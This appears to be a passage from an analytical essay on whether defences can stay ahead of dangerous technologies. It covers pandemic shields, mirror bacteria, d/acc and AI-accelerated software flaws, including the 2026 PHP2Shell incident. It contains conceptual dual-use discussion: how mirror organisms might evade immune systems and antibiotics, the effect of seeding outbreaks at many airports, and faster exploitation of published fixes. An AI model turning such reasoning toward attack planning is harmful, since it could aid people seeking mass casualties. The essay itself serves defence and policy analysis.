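Clancy's paper has a 1 where the first x in the brackets should be. If x is zero, AI makes no difference and the factor should still be 1.49, but the printed version gives 0.60. His conclusion still holds after the correction, because faster science helps defenders whenever x is less than 1, though by much less.

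| Share of the gap that AI closes (x) | Defenders' factor at 2% growth | At 3% growth | Gain from faster science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 1.81 | 22% |
| 25% | 1.32 | 1.50 | 13% |
| 50% | 1.20 | 1.29 | 8% |
| 90% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1% |

The factor can't exceed 1/x, however fast science grows. If AI closes half the gap, the defenders' ratio can be at most twice what it would be with no lead.

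The model counts capabilities without weighting them by how powerful they are. Having 49% more defences is not enough if one of the offensive capabilities is a virus that none of those defences can stop. The model also leaves out hostile governments, which get new technology as early as anyone.

The model's least realistic assumption is that defenders can use new science immediately. If they need L years to turn it into a working defence, the factor becomes (1+g)^(T−L). With g at 2%, T at 20 and L at 10, it falls to 1.22. If L is 25, it falls to 0.91, and faster science favours the attackers. So defenders need to put new technology to use before attackers can get hold of it.

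#### How AI could change the timing

AI may speed up the development of dangerous technologies more than the development of defences against them. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect it to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, though unevenly. Fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, would speed up most. Drug development would speed up less because it depends on slow experiments, and government procedures might hardly speed up at all. In 2020 American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, partly because they have to give the public 15 days' notice. An attacker developing a new virus would also have to do slow laboratory work, but would not have to prove safety or make billions of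 doses.

One advantage for defenders is that the biggest AI developers usually reach a new capability first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) suggests using that lead to prepare. For example, a company whose system can find software flaws could help fix them before weaker systems can find them too.

The lead may be short. Pilz and colleagues report that training an AI system to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. If a dangerous capability became cheaper at the same rate, one that cost $100 million to develop would cost $1 million about three and a half years later. The lead would end sooner if the developer published the model or someone stole it. A lead is also useful only where a defence can be built, and Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields, such as biotechnology,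 may favour attackers so heavily that even a better AI system couldn't provide one.

#### Rushing through the dangerous period

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives two other reasons to speed up all technology. The world would spend less time at each dangerous stage, and richer societies are willing to give up more for safety.

Clancy's figures illustrate the first reason. He used forecasts from a 2022 tournament to estimate the yearly chance that an engineered germ would kill more than 1% of humanity, assuming that AI had not transformed the world. The specialists' forecasts imply about 0.41% a year between 2030 and 2050, and 0.13% after that. Over twenty years, a yearly risk of 0.41% adds up to a 7.9% chance. If the world got through the same stage in ten years, the chance would be 4.0%, but if the faster pace also doubled the yearly risk, the chance would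 again be 7.9%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can raise the total risk if it is dangerous in itself or if governments make extremely bad decisions.

The forecasts are some evidence against Joy, since the specialists expected the danger to decline without anyone giving up biotechnology. They are weak evidence about shields, because nobody knows how much of the decline the specialists attributed to better defences. The tournament's generalist forecasters expected much less danger to begin with, and hardly any decline.

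Clancy's own calculations are less encouraging than his simple model. He considered a programme that improved scientific institutions enough to produce one extra year of progress. The dangerous period would then start a year earlier, so the programme would have to cut the yearly risk by about 2% to reduce the overall risk of extinction. He estimated, from the effect of science on ordinary causes of death, that the cut would be only about 0.26%. Scientists do respond faster in a crisis, as they did to COVID-19, but their effect on the risk would have to be nearly eight times larger than this estimate. Speeding up science in general therefore doesn't seem to remove the need to choose which areas to speed up.

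### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made that choice the basis of a programme in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it "d/acc", for defensive accelerationism. The name plays on "e/acc", a movement that wants to speed up all technology. Buterin shared the movement's enthusiasm for most technology but thought the direction of progress mattered as much as its speed, and that the profit motive alone would not lead it in the right direction.

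He argued that people are freer where defence is easy. Switzerland's mountains, for example, made it hard to conquer and helped its local governments keep their power. But Afghanistan's mountains have also frustrated invaders without making its people free, so the Swiss example doesn't prove much. His better argument is that good defences make it less necessary to decide who can be trusted. An air filter protects people whoever is in charge, whereas Drexler needed a leading force that would behave well.

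Under Buterin's test, a technology should make it easier to protect people than to harm them, and it should do so without making them depend on a large central authority. Air filters, rapid disease tests and software mathematically proved free of certain errors pass. Golden Dome fails the second condition because only a government could run it. A surveillance network that searched every laboratory for replicators would also fail it, unless something like the Foresight Institute's shared control and encryption worked.

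Some people have put money into the idea. Buterin's charitable fund Balvi, which he set up after donating a fortune in cryptocurrency to COVID-19 relief, has paid for open research on vaccines and cleaner indoor air. In 2024 the investment firm Entrepreneur First started a programme for companies working on defensive technology. In January 2026 Buterin set aside 16,384 ether, then worth roughly $45 million, mainly for secure and open software and hardware. That sum is about a quarter of one per cent of the Pentagon's latest request for Golden Dome. These efforts have produced useful projects, but so far nothing on the scale of a shield for a whole population.

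The strategy's two aims, safety and decentralisation, can conflict. Encryption passes Buterin's test, yet it protects people planning an attack as well as everyone else, and nobody can take it away from them. *Thinking Out Loud* observes that the tension between the two aims grows as the risks get larger. If one person with a cheap tool could kill millions, spreading power widely would give more people the ability to do so.

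A more serious problem is that speeding up defence doesn't help if no adequate defence is possible, which critics say is the case with superintelligent AI. Bostrom's strategy would slow dangerous technology down, whereas d/acc as Buterin first described it mostly aimed to speed up protective technology. Buterin partly accepted this objection in a second essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), which proposed making AI users and developers legally liable for harm. If that was not enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. He suggested requiring several international bodies to approve the chips' continued operation, so that no single body controlled them. But cutting computing power is still prevention rather than defence, and it relies on the sort of central power that d/acc was meant to avoid.

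### A checklist for defence to come first

For defence to come first in a particular field, most of the following would have to be true.

1. People can tell early on which technology is dangerous and what would protect against it.
2. Engineers can build and test the defence without first creating the threat.
3. The defence can cover all the important routes of attack, and attackers can't open new ones faster than defenders close them.
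4. Defenders get new tools before attackers do, and can put them to use before attackers catch up.
5. A few governments, companies or charities can pay for the defence without waiting for everyone to agree, and enough people will adopt it.
6. The defence doesn't give attackers a better weapon or provoke a rival into striking before it is ready.

Quantum-resistant encryption does well on nearly all of these. Its weak point is adoption, since banks, governments and manufacturers have to replace the old methods in billions of devices. Drexler's shield does badly, because it needs assemblers first, has to cover the whole biosphere and might provoke a rival to attack.

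## Defences against engineered pathogens and mirror life

Defences against disease already exist and outbreaks regularly test them, so biology offers better evidence about shields than replicators can. Some defences are agent-specific, like a vaccine that protects against one disease and perhaps its close relatives. Others, like air filters, are pathogen-agnostic, meaning that they work against many disease agents, including new viruses, even when no one knows which one is coming.

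### Stockpiles for listed agents

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the American government wanted vaccines and drugs against germs that terrorists might use. Companies had little reason to develop them, because hardly anyone caught these diseases. In 2004 Congress created Project BioShield, which has no connection with the Lifeboat Foundation's programme of the same name. The project set aside $5.6 billion over ten years so that the government could promise to buy such products for a national stockpile.

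The first large contract was with VaxGen, a small company that was to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $877 million. The government cancelled it in 2006 after VaxGen missed its deadlines. Later purchases included an older anthrax vaccine, treatments for anthrax and botulism, a smallpox vaccine called Jynneos and a smallpox drug called tecovirimat.

The two smallpox products had an unplanned test in 2022, when mpox, a milder relative of smallpox, spread around the world. In American studies, two doses of Jynneos cut the risk of mpox by roughly 66% to 89%. But some 20 million doses had expired in earlier years, and when the outbreak began, the national stockpile held only about 2,400 that were ready to use. Regulators had approved tecovirimat based on animal experiments, because infecting people with smallpox would be unethical. When researchers compared it with a placebo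 in mpox patients, it didn't heal their sores any faster.

The bigger weakness is the list itself, which had no coronavirus in 2020. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus that January and American regulators authorised a vaccine in December. That was extraordinarily fast, but official counts had already passed 1.5 million deaths. An attacker can also change a listed germ. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that mousepox with one added gene killed many vaccinated mice.

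Stockpiles still make sense for anthrax. It doesn't spread from person to person, so there is no chain of infection to interrupt, and people who have breathed in the spores need antibiotics quickly.

### Cleaning the air

The agnostic defences mostly deal with germs that spread through indoor air, which include the likeliest causes of a fast pandemic. If the air in a room is well mixed, the concentration of virus in it settles at

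C = G / (V × a)

G is the amount of virus that infected people breathe out per hour, V is the volume of the room and a is the number of times per hour that clean air replaces the room's air. Suppose a classroom of 200 cubic metres has two air changes an hour. Two portable filters that each clean 300 cubic metres an hour would add three more and cut the virus concentration by 60%. Good filters remove at least 99.97% of fine particles, and a portable unit costs a few hundred dollars or less. The formula doesn't cover someone coughing into a neighbour's face, since that air hasn't had time to mix.

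The most encouraging field evidence for ventilation comes from more than 10,000 Italian classrooms in the winter of 2021–22. The risk of catching COVID-19 was at least 80% lower in the best-ventilated classrooms than in those with only open windows. But ventilation was not assigned at random, so the schools may have differed in other ways. In 2023 ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for how much clean air a building needs during an outbreak, but compliance is mostly voluntary.

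Far-ultraviolet lamps inactivate airborne viruses, which has the same effect as extra air changes. Older germicidal lamps emit light at 254 nanometres, which can injure skin and eyes, so installers point them at the ceiling or hide them in ducts. Far-ultraviolet lamps emit light at about 222 nanometres, which hardly penetrates the dead outer layer of the skin or the film of tears over the eye but still damages germs, because they are much smaller. People can therefore work under these lamps.

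Researchers at Columbia University tested far-ultraviolet lamps in a room where staff cleaned mouse cages and found 99.8% less infectious virus in the air. Nobody has shown nearly as large a reduction in illness. The best recent trial of ultraviolet light, published in 2025, used the older kind of lamp in four Australian care homes. The main comparison found about 9% fewer respiratory infections, which could have been chance, and a second analysis found about 12% fewer per week. The lamps were only in shared areas, so residents could still infect each other elsewhere. Far-ultraviolet lamps cost from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars each and remain rare. They also produce a little ozone, so rooms still need fresh air.

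A respirator cleans only the air its wearer breathes. American workplace regulators assume that a properly fitted half-mask reduces exposure to a tenth. Reusable ones cost about $30 each and last for years. Buying two for every American, as the Lifeboat Foundation's plan proposed, would cost about $20 billion, less than 2% of the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for Golden Dome. Governments have bought far fewer. In March 2020 the American stockpile held about 1% of the masks that officials thought a year-long pandemic would require.

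People also have to wear the respirators. In a trial in Bangladesh in 2020 and 2021, a campaign raised the share of villagers wearing a mask properly from 13% to 42%, and confirmed cases of COVID-19 with symptoms fell by about 9%. The masks were cloth and surgical ones, which leak much more than respirators, and most villagers still didn't wear them properly. The trial is a fair guide to what a campaign with low uptake can achieve during a moderately deadly disease, but it doesn't show what people would do if the disease killed a third of those it infected.

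Most of these measures work better with early warning. An ordinary laboratory test looks for one germ, but metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. If an unrecognised sequence grows exponentially in a city's sewage, scientists can investigate it before doctors notice an unusual disease. SecureBio, an American non-profit, sequences wastewater from several cities for this purpose, and American health officials have tested wastewater from arriving aircraft. Viruses that infect people make up a tiny fraction of the material in sewage, so the laboratory has to read billions of fragments, which can cost thousands of dollars per sample. Present networks are too sparse to guarantee early detection.

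### Why a leaky shield can be enough

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people that each infected person infects. If it starts at R₀, and two independent measures cut transmission by the fractions a and b, it becomes

R = R₀ × (1−a) × (1−b)

An outbreak shrinks once R is below 1, so the measures together have to cut transmission by more than 1 − 1/R₀. For an R₀ of 6, about that of the Delta variant of COVID-19, this means more than five sixths. Two measures that each cut transmission by 60% bring R down to 6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.96, which is just enough. Either one alone would leave R at 2.4.

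The distancing, masks and travel limits that people adopted against COVID-19 all but eliminated influenza in the winter of 2020–21, and nobody has confirmed a natural case of one lineage, B/Yamagata, since March 2020. Influenza usually has an R of around 1.3, so cutting transmission by about a quarter is enough to make it decline. The same measures didn't eliminate COVID-19, which started with an R of about 3 and needed a cut of two thirds.

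An R of 0.96 is a narrow escape. The number of new infections takes about 17 rounds of transmission to halve, or nearly three months if each round lasts five days. An outbreak that starts with N cases eventually reaches a total of

N / (1−R)

so a thousand cases become 25,000. A third measure that cuts transmission by just 30% would lower R to 0.67 and the total to about 3,000. Small improvements are worth most near the threshold, which is the opposite of missile defence, where the last few percent of protection cost the most and save the fewest cities.

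The assumption of 60% is generous. If each measure were as weak as the lamps in the Australian care homes, it would take about 14 independent measures to bring an R of 6 below 1. A defender therefore needs strong measures in most of the places where people infect each other, including homes.

### What breaks the calculation

The multiplication depends on the two measures failing for different people. Suppose that 60% of people use each measure and that either one fully protects its user. If the choices are independent, only 16% use neither, and R is 0.96. If the same 40% refuse both, R is 2.4. This common-mode failure is likely because someone who distrusts the government enough to refuse a respirator may also refuse a vaccine. Refusers also tend to live near and socialise with each other, which raises R further among them. Filters and lamps in public buildings avoid part of this problem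 because nobody has to cooperate once they are running.

Germs can also spread through food, touch or outdoor contact, which neither measure affects. If these routes account for a fifth of infections, R is 6 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.16), or about 1.97. If they account for more than a sixth, even perfect protection on all other routes can't bring R below 1.

| Measures against a germ with R₀ = 6 | R | Total infections, starting from 1,000 |
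|---|---|---|
| Two independent measures, 60% each | 0.96 | 25,000 |
| The same, plus a third of 30% | 0.67 | about 3,000 |
| Two measures, but the same 40% of people refuse both | 2.4 | epidemic |
| Two independent measures, but a fifth of infections take other routes | 1.97 | epidemic |

An attacker can start with far more than a thousand cases. Someone who infected 10,000 people at once in several airports would cause 250,000 infections in total with R at 0.96, and about 30,000 with R at 0.67. The outbreak would still end because R is below 1, but the hospitals might not cope. Releasing several different germs would be worse for a defence built on vaccines than for one built on filters, because filters don't have to be redesigned for each germ.

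Delay does similar damage. At an R of 6 and five days per round, one case grows to about 47,000 in a month. If the outbreak were found a week earlier, the response would start with about one-twelfth as many cases. Unlike respirators in a warehouse, measures already running when the germ arrives, such as filters, avoid the delay.

More people may also become able to attempt such an attack. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

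None of these problems is a reason to think a shield against contagious disease is impossible. Most of the tools exist, are cheap by military standards, and threaten nobody. They still need large-scale installation and good trials of how much transmission they prevent when several are used together.

### Mirror life

All of this assumes that human bodies can fight the germ and that it dies out once people stop passing it on, but both assumptions might be false for mirror bacteria.

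Many of life's molecules are chiral, meaning that they differ from their mirror images as a left hand differs from a right. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Mirror life would be organisms whose chiral molecules all had the opposite handedness. Evolution can't produce them from existing life, because it proceeds in small steps and a cell would have to reverse all of its chiral molecules at once. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), nobody has reported making a mirror organism, but scientists have begun early work towards it.

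A mirror bacterium would function internally much like an ordinary one, since all its parts would fit each other, but it would interact differently with other organisms. Immune cells recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of molecules on the bacterial surface, and enzymes in blood and tears break down bacterial cell walls. To build a lasting response, the body also has to cut up bacterial proteins and display the pieces to immune cells. Each of these steps depends on molecules fitting together, and a reversed molecule might fit as badly as a left hand in a right glove. People born without one of these defences often need constant preventive treatment to avoid life-threatening infections with ordinary bacteria, and mirror bacteria might evade several of the defences at once.

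Outside the body, viruses called phages and single-celled predators called protists keep bacteria in check. Phages need to attach to a bacterium's surface and use its machinery to copy themselves, but they would not be able to copy themselves with a mirror bacterium's machinery, which has the opposite handedness. Protists might fail to recognise or digest mirror bacteria.

Mirror bacteria would be able to use fewer nutrients than ordinary bacteria, because many nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for them. But Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, explains that some nutrients, including certain products of fermentation, have no handedness, and that many microbes build what they need from carbon dioxide and other simple chemicals. Someone could also engineer mirror bacteria to digest ordinary sugars.

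### Why scientists asked that nobody make it

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in the journal *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. Some of them had earlier worked towards creating mirror cells. The group concluded that mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures, should not be created" unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

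Countermeasures against mirror bacteria "might offer some limited or localized protection" but could not prevent widespread harm, according to a passage quoted in The Week's *Mirror bacteria could pose major health risks*. WHO explains that most antibiotics have a handedness that matches their target, so only a few existing ones would work. Scientists could probably develop new antibiotics and vaccines, but would then have to make and distribute them worldwide during a pandemic, and the bacteria might become resistant. Doing the same for every threatened species of animal and plant "would likely not be possible".

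Researchers have since tested part of this without making a mirror bacterium. By symmetry, the mirror image of an antibiotic should affect ordinary bacteria exactly as the ordinary antibiotic would affect mirror bacteria. The researchers made mirror versions of four antibiotics and tried them on 18 kinds of bacteria. Three had no effect at the highest concentration tested. The fourth affected only a few of the 18 kinds and was at least 500 times weaker than the original. The ordinary versions of these four drugs would therefore be nearly useless against mirror bacteria.

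The same symmetry implies that the mirror versions would work well against mirror bacteria. Mice tolerated moderate doses of all four, although very high doses of two killed every animal. The researchers also injected mice with fragments of mirror protein. The fragments produced no detectable antibodies on their own, but produced plenty when attached to an ordinary carrier protein. These results make an agent-specific shield for people more plausible, though nobody has tested one against an infection.

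Detection would need new tools too. Standard sequencing relies on natural enzymes, which can't copy mirror DNA, so the wastewater networks would miss it. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported on a possible way to detect mirror organisms. Earlier detection would help a laboratory contain a spill, but it would not remove bacteria that had already spread through a forest.

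Filters, respirators, heat, bleach and ultraviolet light would still work against mirror life, because they don't depend on a germ's handedness. They could make a hospital ward safe, but not a wheat field.

### The case that the danger is overstated

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the evidence for immune evasion is weak. He told BBC Science Focus (*"Mirror life is a very, very bad idea"*) that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also said that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He expects mirror organisms to be far less of a threat than drug-resistant germs or viruses that jump from animals to people.

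His point about antibiotics is partly right, as the mouse experiments suggest, but hospitals do not have the drugs that chemists could make. Whether he is right about the immune system depends on the conditions. The mice responded strongly to mirror fragments that researchers had attached to a carrier protein, which a mirror bacterium would not supply. But a whole bacterium carries many more molecules than a short fragment, and the immune system may recognise some of them. Ireland notes that the sugar chains the immune system uses to tell the body's own cells from foreign ones already vary in handedness between species. Nobody has settled the question, and Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank offering grants for such work, calls it the next big thing to check.

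A second dispute is over whether mirror organisms could survive in the wild. The preprint *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026) models their competition for food with existing life. A critic who signed as "relman" on the annotation site Hypothesis quotes it as describing a successful invasion as "highly unlikely under realistic conditions", and objects that it repeatedly neglects predators and viruses, which control bacterial numbers in many environments.

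A population grows if its members multiply faster than they die. In an invented example, ordinary bacteria in a lake multiply at a rate of 1.0 per day and die at the same rate, with predators and viruses accounting for 0.8 and other causes for 0.2. Mirror bacteria that escaped the predators and viruses would die at only 0.2 per day. Even if scarce food limited them to multiplying at 0.3 per day, their numbers would double about every week. At 0.1 per day, they would die out. The preprint's conclusion therefore holds only where food is scarce enough to outweigh the lack of predators and viruses, and that probably differs between a lake, a field and an animal's gut.

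Even if the dissenters are right about how dangerous mirror bacteria would be, there is little reason to make them now. Chemists can produce mirror molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs, without a living mirror cell, and WHO sees few other benefits to making one. Scientists can also use isolated molecules to study the immune system's response. Waiting for the results would sacrifice little, and a mistaken release might be irreversible.

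### What funders and scientific bodies have decided

There is still time to wait. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, puts mirror life ten to thirty years away. Nobody has yet built even an ordinary living cell from non-living parts. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* cites the technical report's estimate that success within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which lasted 13 years and cost nearly $3.8 billion.

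Funders have pulled back from efforts to create mirror life. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a project to design and build mirror cells, and Chinese and European agencies supported related work. Those projects have since shrunk or stopped, according to Ireland, and several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. Renaissance Philanthropy published its refusal in November 2025. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

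Scientific bodies broadly agree on the goal but not on how to enforce it. Participants in a 2025 conference on the future of biotechnology signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to define "red lines" well before the technology is feasible. In July 2026 Fady was still arguing for a moratorium as a sensible first step.

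Most of the disagreement is about where research should stop. Ribosomes assemble a cell's proteins. A mirror ribosome would make mirror drugs easier to manufacture, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Some scientists want to forbid making one, while others would allow it outside a living cell. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva foundation, argued for clear, narrow red lines instead of sweeping rules. Sebastian Oehm, who helped to write the 2024 warning, wants the limit set well short of the final step, because if it were set just before that step, even a small violation could put the world at risk.

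Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) give defence the lowest priority in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, the fullest plan so far. They argue that containment and defence might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to commit itself not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so, and to seek joint restraint with China. They treat countermeasures only as "constrained contingencies".

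### Germs that stay in the environment

Mirror bacteria would be much harder to shield against than an engineered influenza because they could live outside a host. Health workers eradicated smallpox, which had an R₀ of perhaps 3.5 to 6, with a vaccine and careful contact tracing. They didn't reach everyone, but the virus lived only in people, so it died out when it could no longer spread from person to person.

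A germ that also lives in soil or water keeps starting new chains of infection. If v people catch it from the environment in each round of transmission, the number of cases settles at

v / (1−R)

per round instead of falling to zero. With v at 100 and R at 0.96, there would be 2,500 new cases in every round, indefinitely. Even if people never infected each other, the 100 would continue, and v would rise as the germ spread to new places.

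Gruinard, a Scottish island of about two square kilometres, shows how hard such contamination can be to remove. British scientists tested anthrax bombs there in 1942, and the spores kept the island closed for decades. In 1986 a contractor soaked the contaminated ground with 280 tonnes of formaldehyde diluted in seawater, and the government declared the island safe in 1990. Anthrax spores mostly lie dormant in soil, but mirror bacteria might multiply there and spread across a continent.

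Engineers could try to create a predator for mirror bacteria, such as a mirror phage. It might greatly reduce their numbers but probably would not exterminate them, because phages and bacteria usually persist together. It would also be another self-copying mirror entity released into the wild, much like the replicating defenders that Kurzweil wanted and Freitas thought unnecessary.

A shield is therefore plausible against a germ that depends on people to spread, if known measures can cut transmission through its main routes below the level needed to sustain an outbreak. The same measures would protect people inside filtered buildings from a germ that can live and multiply without human hosts, but those people would still need crops from the fields outside.

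## Defences against software attack and against advanced AI

Programmers have been defending computers against self-copying invaders since the 1980s. Kurzweil made these computer viruses his main evidence that shields can work.

### Kurzweil's test case

When computer viruses first appeared, people feared that more sophisticated ones would destroy the networks they spread through. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, a reply to Joy, pointed out that this had not happened. Programmers had responded to new viruses with new defences, and he estimated the damage at much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and communication links. These defences developed without an overall design, in an industry with hardly any regulation.

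He took only "a small measure of comfort" from the example. He answered the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone by arguing that this is why they are common, since people are more willing to release them and everyone else responds half-heartedly. He thought fewer people would release something that could kill on a large scale, and that society would respond to it far more vigorously.

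People have improved software defences largely by learning from attacks that succeeded. In November 1988 a program written by the student Robert Morris spread to perhaps a tenth of the computers on the early internet, and the American government set up the first computer emergency response team within weeks. This approach might fail against replicators, because the first attack might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

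Suppose attackers invent 100 new kinds of attack in a century, each with a 10% chance of getting through the first time, and defenders learn to stop each kind after its first use. Computer users would suffer about ten bad attacks and recover from each. If a single success would end civilisation, the chance of surviving all 100 would be 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Kurzweil's reply helps here, because if the weapon's deadliness deterred 99 of the 100 attackers, the chance of survival would rise to 90%. But deadliness would not deter someone who wanted mass death, and the vigorous response would have to come before the first attack.

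Defenders can search their own software for flaws and fix them before an attack, and AI has made that search much faster.

### AI that finds flaws for both sides

Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes several milestones from the summer of 2025. The AI company XBOW reached the top of the American rankings on HackerOne, a site where researchers report software flaws for rewards, after submitting more than 1,000 flaws in a few months. Seven teams in an American military research contest found 54 new flaws with four hours of computing. Attackers were using AI too. Ukrainian officials discovered Russian malware that used a language model to generate its commands during an attack.

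By May 2026, Anthropic and its partners had used the company's Mythos model to find more than 23,000 flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects in six weeks, according to *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (Cimpanu, 2026). They rated 6,202 of these flaws as serious or probably serious.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a defender gains if both sides tend to find the same flaws. Some evidence now suggests that they do. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90 day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* describes a researcher who told an online shop about a flaw that let customers buy expensive goods for free. Ten other people had already reported it within six weeks. A specialist who sorts such reports sees many duplicates within days of a new discovery.

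If ten honest researchers have found a flaw, a criminal with similar tools may well have found it too. None of them can exploit the flaw once it is fixed, so the outcome depends on how quickly the fix reaches the people who need it.

Publishing a fix starts a race, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what was wrong. According to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), AI may leave organisations only hours to install a fix, where they used to have days or weeks. Suppose that owners update half of the remaining vulnerable machines every H days. If attackers need t days to build a working attack, the share of machines still open to it is

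2^(−t/H)

| Time attackers need after the fix comes out | Still vulnerable if half update every 10 days | Still vulnerable if half update every day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12.5% | practically 0 |
| 7 days | 62% | 0.8% |
| 1 day | 93% | 50% |

AI that cuts the attackers' time from 30 days to one therefore turns a fairly safe network into an almost completely exposed one, unless owners update faster too. Automatic updates help, but they don't reach everyone. In July 2026 the makers of WordPress, a popular program for running websites, fixed a serious flaw that a researcher at Searchlight Cyber had discovered. Many sites updated themselves at once, but millions remained vulnerable.

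The number of fixes is also a problem. Microsoft released more than 600 in July 2026, a record. If suppliers publish r fixes a month and a customer takes w months on average to install each one, the customer has r × w known but unfixed flaws at any time. At 50 fixes a month and a delay of half a month, the customer has 25 such flaws. At 600 fixes a month and the same delay, the customer has 300, and would have to install each fix in little more than a day to get back to 25. No customer uses everything Microsoft sells, so the real numbers are lower, but they grow in the same way.

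Some defences remove a whole class of flaws at once. Many serious flaws come from mistakes in how programs handle memory, which newer programming languages such as Rust largely prevent. Rewriting old software in such a language would protect against memory flaws that nobody has found yet, much as cleaning the air in a building protects against germs that nobody has identified. But rewriting is slow and expensive, and the world still depends on a great deal of old software.

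### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a free programming language, powers about 70% of websites. In 2024, it had its first outside security audit in years. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer fixing another problem at the time noticed a memory fault that might let an attacker take control of a server, though nobody could show how. Every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs, and the security team, which worked by consensus, feared choosing the wrong one. The work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the foundation later called "a structural failure".

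AI-assisted researchers then found out how dangerous the fault was. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, twelve days into an audit, reported a way to run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security company Wiz found another way to exploit it two weeks later. The foundation made repairing the fault its top priority, and the work took ten weeks.

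The foundation planned to give the biggest web hosts the fixes before the flaws were announced. But the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online on 20 October, two days before the intended release, and the project published the fixes the next day. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), many of the people responsible for servers spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had worked.

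Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of none that had succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). The first good evidence of success came on 24 October from three decoy servers set up by the researcher Adel Karimi. He warned that the decoys' settings made the attack easier, so they didn't show how often it would work elsewhere (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*).

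The Israeli security company Dream said that a group probably linked to China took over 25 servers on 25 October, including three in a network affiliated with the United States government. The servers ran firewall software, which is meant to keep intruders out. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports signs that the group used AI to help write its tools. Palo Alto Networks, a large firewall maker, separately confirmed attacks on its own products, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026).

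The mass break-ins that many people had expected did not happen. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported on 27 October that there was no sign of them, and that one security team had withdrawn an earlier report of an attack on a European government agency because it could not confirm that the PHP flaws were involved. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported that three days later attackers still had not broken into any WordPress site through the flaws, although more than 22.6 million exposed systems were potentially affected.

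#### Good defence or good luck?

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the private distribution of fixes with preventing many break-ins, since most of the information stayed secret. But he wrote "We got lucky", because the flaws were hard to exploit. He blames part of the danger on a lack of funding. Huge companies depend on PHP but pay little towards its upkeep, while AI is increasing the number of reports its few maintainers receive. Between July and mid-October 2026, the security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

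Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, blames the crisis on repairs that programmers had put off for too long. The dates support this view, since PHP's developers left the fault unrepaired for about two years, then repaired it in ten weeks once they knew it was urgent. Better AI would have shown them the danger sooner, but they would still have had to choose between imperfect repairs.

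The danger also continued after October. On 23 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw had reopened the same line of attack. In December, people in the industry were still arguing over whether they had overreacted, the question Irei (2026) put to them in *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

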